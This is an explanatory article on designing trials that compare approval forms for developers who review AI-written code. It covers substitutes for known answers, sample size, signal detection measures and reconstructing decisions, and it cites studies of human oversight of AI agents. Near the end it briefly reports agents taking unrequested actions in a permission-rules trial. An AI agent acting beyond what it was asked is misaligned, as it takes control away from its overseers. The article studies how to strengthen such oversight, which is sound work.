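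## How to test whether a form improves decisions

To find out whether one approval form leads to fewer mistakes than another, researchers have to know which decisions were mistakes, and in most trials and many reviews nobody knows. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) explains that a jury's verdict can be correct in two senses. It can follow from the evidence the jurors heard, or it can match what really happened. If jurors acquit a guilty person because the evidence is weak, their verdict is correct only in the first sense.

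### Substitutes for the right answer

In jury research, the best-known substitute for knowing the correct verdict is agreement with a judge. In two studies of US criminal trials, one from the 1950s and one from 2000–01, judges said how they would have decided the cases before them. Excluding hung juries, they agreed with the jury in 80% of cases in the first study and 77% in the second. Chance would have produced about 62% agreement, because both judges and juries usually favour conviction.

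Spencer estimates accuracy from these figures. Suppose a judge and a jury are each right with probability *p* and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% gives a *p* of about 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because a judge and jury who hear the same misleading witness may make the same mistake, and the formula counts some shared mistakes as successes. For the same reason, a form could raise agreement by leading jurors to make the same errors as the judge. The unchanged agreement between judges and juries that used question trails therefore doesn't show whether the trails made verdicts more accurate.

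Experts make mistakes too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. The person was wrong in nearly half of the disagreements. Rechecking only the disagreements biases the test towards the reviewer being tested, because any correction to the reference answers can only raise that reviewer's score. When Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 AI-written code changes in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, they avoided this bias by rechecking all 90 labels, of which they changed 11.

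A few cases have a known answer, such as convictions that DNA evidence later showed were wrong. But these cases are unusual, so a form that helps with them may not help with ordinary ones.

With **planted errors**, researchers put a known flaw into an item and count how many reviewers stop it, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. This is the most useful method for comparing forms, but planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues planted errors in restaurant recommendations, such as an expensive restaurant for someone on a budget. A customer review that exposed the error was always on the screen, and five AI judges together caught at least 99% of the errors. Hidden errors might have been much harder to catch.

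Items without a planted flaw can still contain a real one. Of the 30 code changes that Shen and colleagues first labelled correct, three turned out to be wrong. If a reviewer had rejected one of them for the right reason, the test would have counted it as a false rejection.

**Repeat judgments** of the same case show how much a reviewer's decisions vary by chance, even when no one knows the right answer. They don't show whether those decisions are correct, because a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent.

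The cheapest substitute for known correct answers is a **majority label from stronger AI models**, but it hides any error that most of the models share. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's accuracy test has this weakness. The risk is greater when AI also wrote the items. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that AI authors and reviewers may have the same blind spots if they use related models, and proposes planting known defects to check for this.

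### A trial of three forms

Suppose a company wants to compare three forms for developers who review AI-written code changes: binary approval, a graded score and itemised criteria. It randomly assigns each developer to one form. If it randomised the form for each code change instead, developers could remember the itemised criteria and apply them when they returned to the binary form.

The instructions must be the same for everyone, as an earlier experiment on code review shows. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them working engineers, to review a code change with two security flaws. One flaw exposed private data in an error message, and the other was an outdated method of protecting passwords:

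| What reviewers received | Found the exposed data | Found the outdated method |
|---|---:|---:|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| An instruction to look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The instruction and a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The instruction and a checklist tailored to the change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

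The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist clearly added to it. If Braz and colleagues had compared the checklists only with the top row, the checklists would have seemed to cause that difference. But their groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from the checklists. For the exposed data, the results are compatible with the general checklist raising or lowering detection by more than 20 percentage points. The code always had both flaws, so the experiment couldn't measure how often a checklist makes people reject sound code.

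In the new trial, every developer therefore reads the same five requirements and the same rule, which is to approve a change only if it meets them all:

- It does what the request asked for.
- It changes nothing else.
- Its tests would fail without it.
- It keeps passwords and private data out of the code and the logs.
- The company can undo it.

People should write these requirements. Zhang and colleagues had two people choose the better answer in 100 pairs from RubricBench. The two were right 92% of the time with human-written criteria and 61% of the time with AI-written criteria.

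Developers with the binary form apply the rule in their heads and click approve or reject. Those with the graded form choose from five described points, where 4 means "meets every requirement, with minor doubts", and the software approves at 4 or above. Those with the itemised form answer yes or no to each requirement, and the software approves if every answer is yes. The itemised form may reject more sound changes, because each requirement adds a chance of a mistaken "no" and a single "no" is enough to reject. To measure this effect, developers in that group also record their own overall decision before they see the software's.

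Everyone sees the same information about each change and has the same total time, averaging five minutes per change. A form that takes longer to fill in leaves less time to read the code, as it would at work.

One in 50 changes has a serious flaw. Some of these flaws are planted, and others come from real changes that later caused trouble. Developers know that the batch includes flawed changes but not how many. None of the changes can reach the company's live systems. Two engineers who don't take part in the trial check that each change is correctly labeled as flawed or sound.

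Before the trial starts, the company should write down its main comparison, its cut-off and how heavily it will weigh each kind of error. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that without concrete standards, a company can later defend almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible.

### How many code changes the trial needs

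Suppose developers approve 20% of the flawed changes with the binary form, and the company wants to know whether another form can cut this to 10%. It uses the conventional 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power). The number of flawed changes needed for each form is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If one change in 50 has a flaw, developers would have to review 9,800 changes with each form to find 196 flawed ones.

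This assumes that every decision is independent. In practice, a careless developer will miss several flaws, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than one decision each by ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of flawed changes per developer and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are. With ten flawed changes each and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Comparing all three pairs of forms also gives chance three opportunities to produce a false result, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold:

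| What the calculation allows for | Flawed changes per form | All changes per form |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent decisions, one comparison | 196 | 9,800 |
| Ten flawed changes per developer | 372 | 18,600 |
| Ten flawed changes per developer, three comparisons | 498 | 24,900 |

The last row requires about 50 developers per form, each reviewing 500 changes. At five minutes a change, that is roughly a week's work for each of 150 people. The company doesn't need 24,900 different changes, because several developers can review the same one. But if all the developers saw the same ten flaws, the result might depend on those particular flaws, so the company should draw flaws from a larger pool.

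Raising the share of flawed changes to one in ten would cut the work by four-fifths, but it would probably also change how people behave. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, but 30% when only 1% did. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people typically also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, which suggests they demand more evidence before reporting one. A form that works well when flaws are common might therefore help little when they are rare. The company could test all three forms at one in ten, then compare the most promising with binary approval at one in 50.

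The one-in-50 rate is an assumption, and the company should check it against its own history. Shen and colleagues report that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular coding benchmark. At that rate, about 1,050 changes would include 196 flawed ones. But for 32 of the 55 changes they finally labelled wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked, so the share of serious flaws is probably lower.

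Few small companies could afford a trial of this size. Langer and colleagues describe a similar choice between checklists and tests for checking whether companies comply with the EU's rules on human oversight. An auditor can easily tick "the reviewer has received training", but that doesn't show that the reviewer catches errors. Tests with real reviewers can show this, but they are expensive and their results may not apply to a different job. As one compromise, the researchers suggest running such tests when a checklist gives no clear answer.

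### Stricter, or better at spotting flaws?

A form can reduce false approvals simply by making people reject more of everything. Suppose a trial in which half of the changes are flawed finds that two forms are equally accurate. The table applies their error rates to 1,000 ordinary changes, 20 of them flawed, and assumes that each false rejection wastes $50 of a developer's time:

| | Form A | Form B |
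|---|---:|---:|
| False approval rate | 20% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy when half of the changes are flawed | 85% | 85% |
| False approvals in 1,000 ordinary changes | 4 | 2 |
| False rejections in 1,000 ordinary changes | 98 | 196 |
| Total cost if a false approval costs $1,000 | $8,900 | $11,800 |
| Total cost if a false approval costs $5,000 | $24,900 | $19,800 |

Form B prevents two false approvals but adds 98 false rejections. It is the better choice only if a false approval costs more than 49 times as much as a false rejection, which here means more than $2,450.

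Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, can show whether form B does anything besides making people stricter. Let *H* be the share of flawed changes that reviewers reject and *F* the share of sound changes they reject. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Then

discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

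A higher *d′* means reviewers are better at telling flawed changes from sound ones, and a lower *c* means they are stricter. Both forms have a *d′* of 2.12, but *c* is 0.22 for form A and −0.22 for form B. The company might get the same result as form B by keeping form A and telling reviewers to reject more doubtful changes. A form with a 10% rate of each error would have a *d′* of 2.56 and cost less than A or B at either price.

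The theory also gives the best level of strictness. According to the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), simplified here to count only the costs of errors, a reviewer should reject a change when the evidence is more likely to come from a flawed change than from a sound one by a factor of at least

(share sound ÷ share flawed) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false approval)

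If a false approval costs $1,000, the threshold is 49 × 0.05 = 2.45, so a reviewer needs fairly strong evidence of a flaw to reject. If it costs $5,000, the threshold falls to 0.49, and even weak evidence justifies a rejection.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that AI recommendations changed how strictly people judged, which overall accuracy didn't reveal. They had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received an AI recommendation, some explored the evidence with AI help but no recommendation, and others had no AI help. Overall accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups, but people with a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their threshold shifted just as much. Word puzzles are very different from code review,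 so this result is only a reason to measure both accuracy and strictness in the company's trial.

Chen and colleagues found a larger shift in AI judges. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the assistant had checked its work. As these accounts became more detailed, the judges still caught nearly all the planted errors, but the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most suspicious judge rose from 58% to 96%. A test with only flawed items would not have shown this increase.

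### Can someone else reconstruct the decision?

A trial can measure accountability as well as accuracy, for example by checking whether the reason given for a rejection identifies the real flaw. A developer who rejects a change because of its layout, without noticing that it exposes passwords, has stopped it by luck. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the rejected errors came with the right reason. Shen and colleagues also found that most rejections of wrong code cited the defect that the failing test had checked for, though AI models classified the reasons and no person validated the classifications. In the trial of the three forms, the company could ask for a reason after a random sample of decisions, so that developers using the binary form also give reasons.

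A second measure is whether another person can reconstruct the decision. The company gives an engineer the saved form, with the final result hidden, and asks three questions:

- What did the developer check?
- Which requirement, if any, did the change fail?
- Did the software approve it?

The researchers compare the engineer's answers with a screen recording of the review. The itemised form has an advantage here because it saves more of the developer's answers, but those answers can be false. For example, a developer might tick the requirement about tests without opening them, which the recording would show. The company should therefore report how many decisions the engineer could reconstruct and how many of the recorded checks took place.

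### Trials with people who oversee AI

Several trials from 2026 compared ways for people to review an AI system's work, but they mainly varied what people saw on the screen or when they decided. None compared binary approval, graded scores and itemised criteria for approving an agent's actions. In the closest comparison of answer forms, lawyers either scored AI-written documents against a list or chose the better of two. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

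Hossain and colleagues' trial of four approval screens counted both kinds of error, so we can separate discrimination from strictness. From the shortest screen to the one organised around the action's combined effect, *d′* (discrimination) rose from 1.26 to 1.77 and *c* (bias towards approval) fell from 0.75 to 0.19, so reviewers were both better at recognising harmful requests and stricter. These figures are rough because they pool the decisions of 20 people per screen. The share of correct answers about what was happening also rose, from 57.1% to 81.7%, which suggests that reviewers weren't simply more suspicious. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests whose harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, the same number as with a plain log.

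Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that was closer to itemised criteria. It listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made, and 12 people used it to check the agent's answers. Compared with the standard display, people found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but its results are a good reason not to judge a form by its users' confidence.

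Yan's trial of permission rules supports the same conclusion. The group that set rules in advance stopped the fewest unrequested actions, yet its ratings of how much control people had didn't reliably differ from the other groups'. However, Yan added late recruits only to the group that set rules, which weakened the random assignment. To avoid this problem, the company should keep assigning developers to all three forms until its trial ends.

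*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat view with a workflow view of an agent's finished task. It separately measured how well people understood what the agent had done and whether they could tell that the task was complete. The three-form trial also needs to measure developers' understanding separately from their decisions, because a developer can follow every step of a code change and still approve a flaw.
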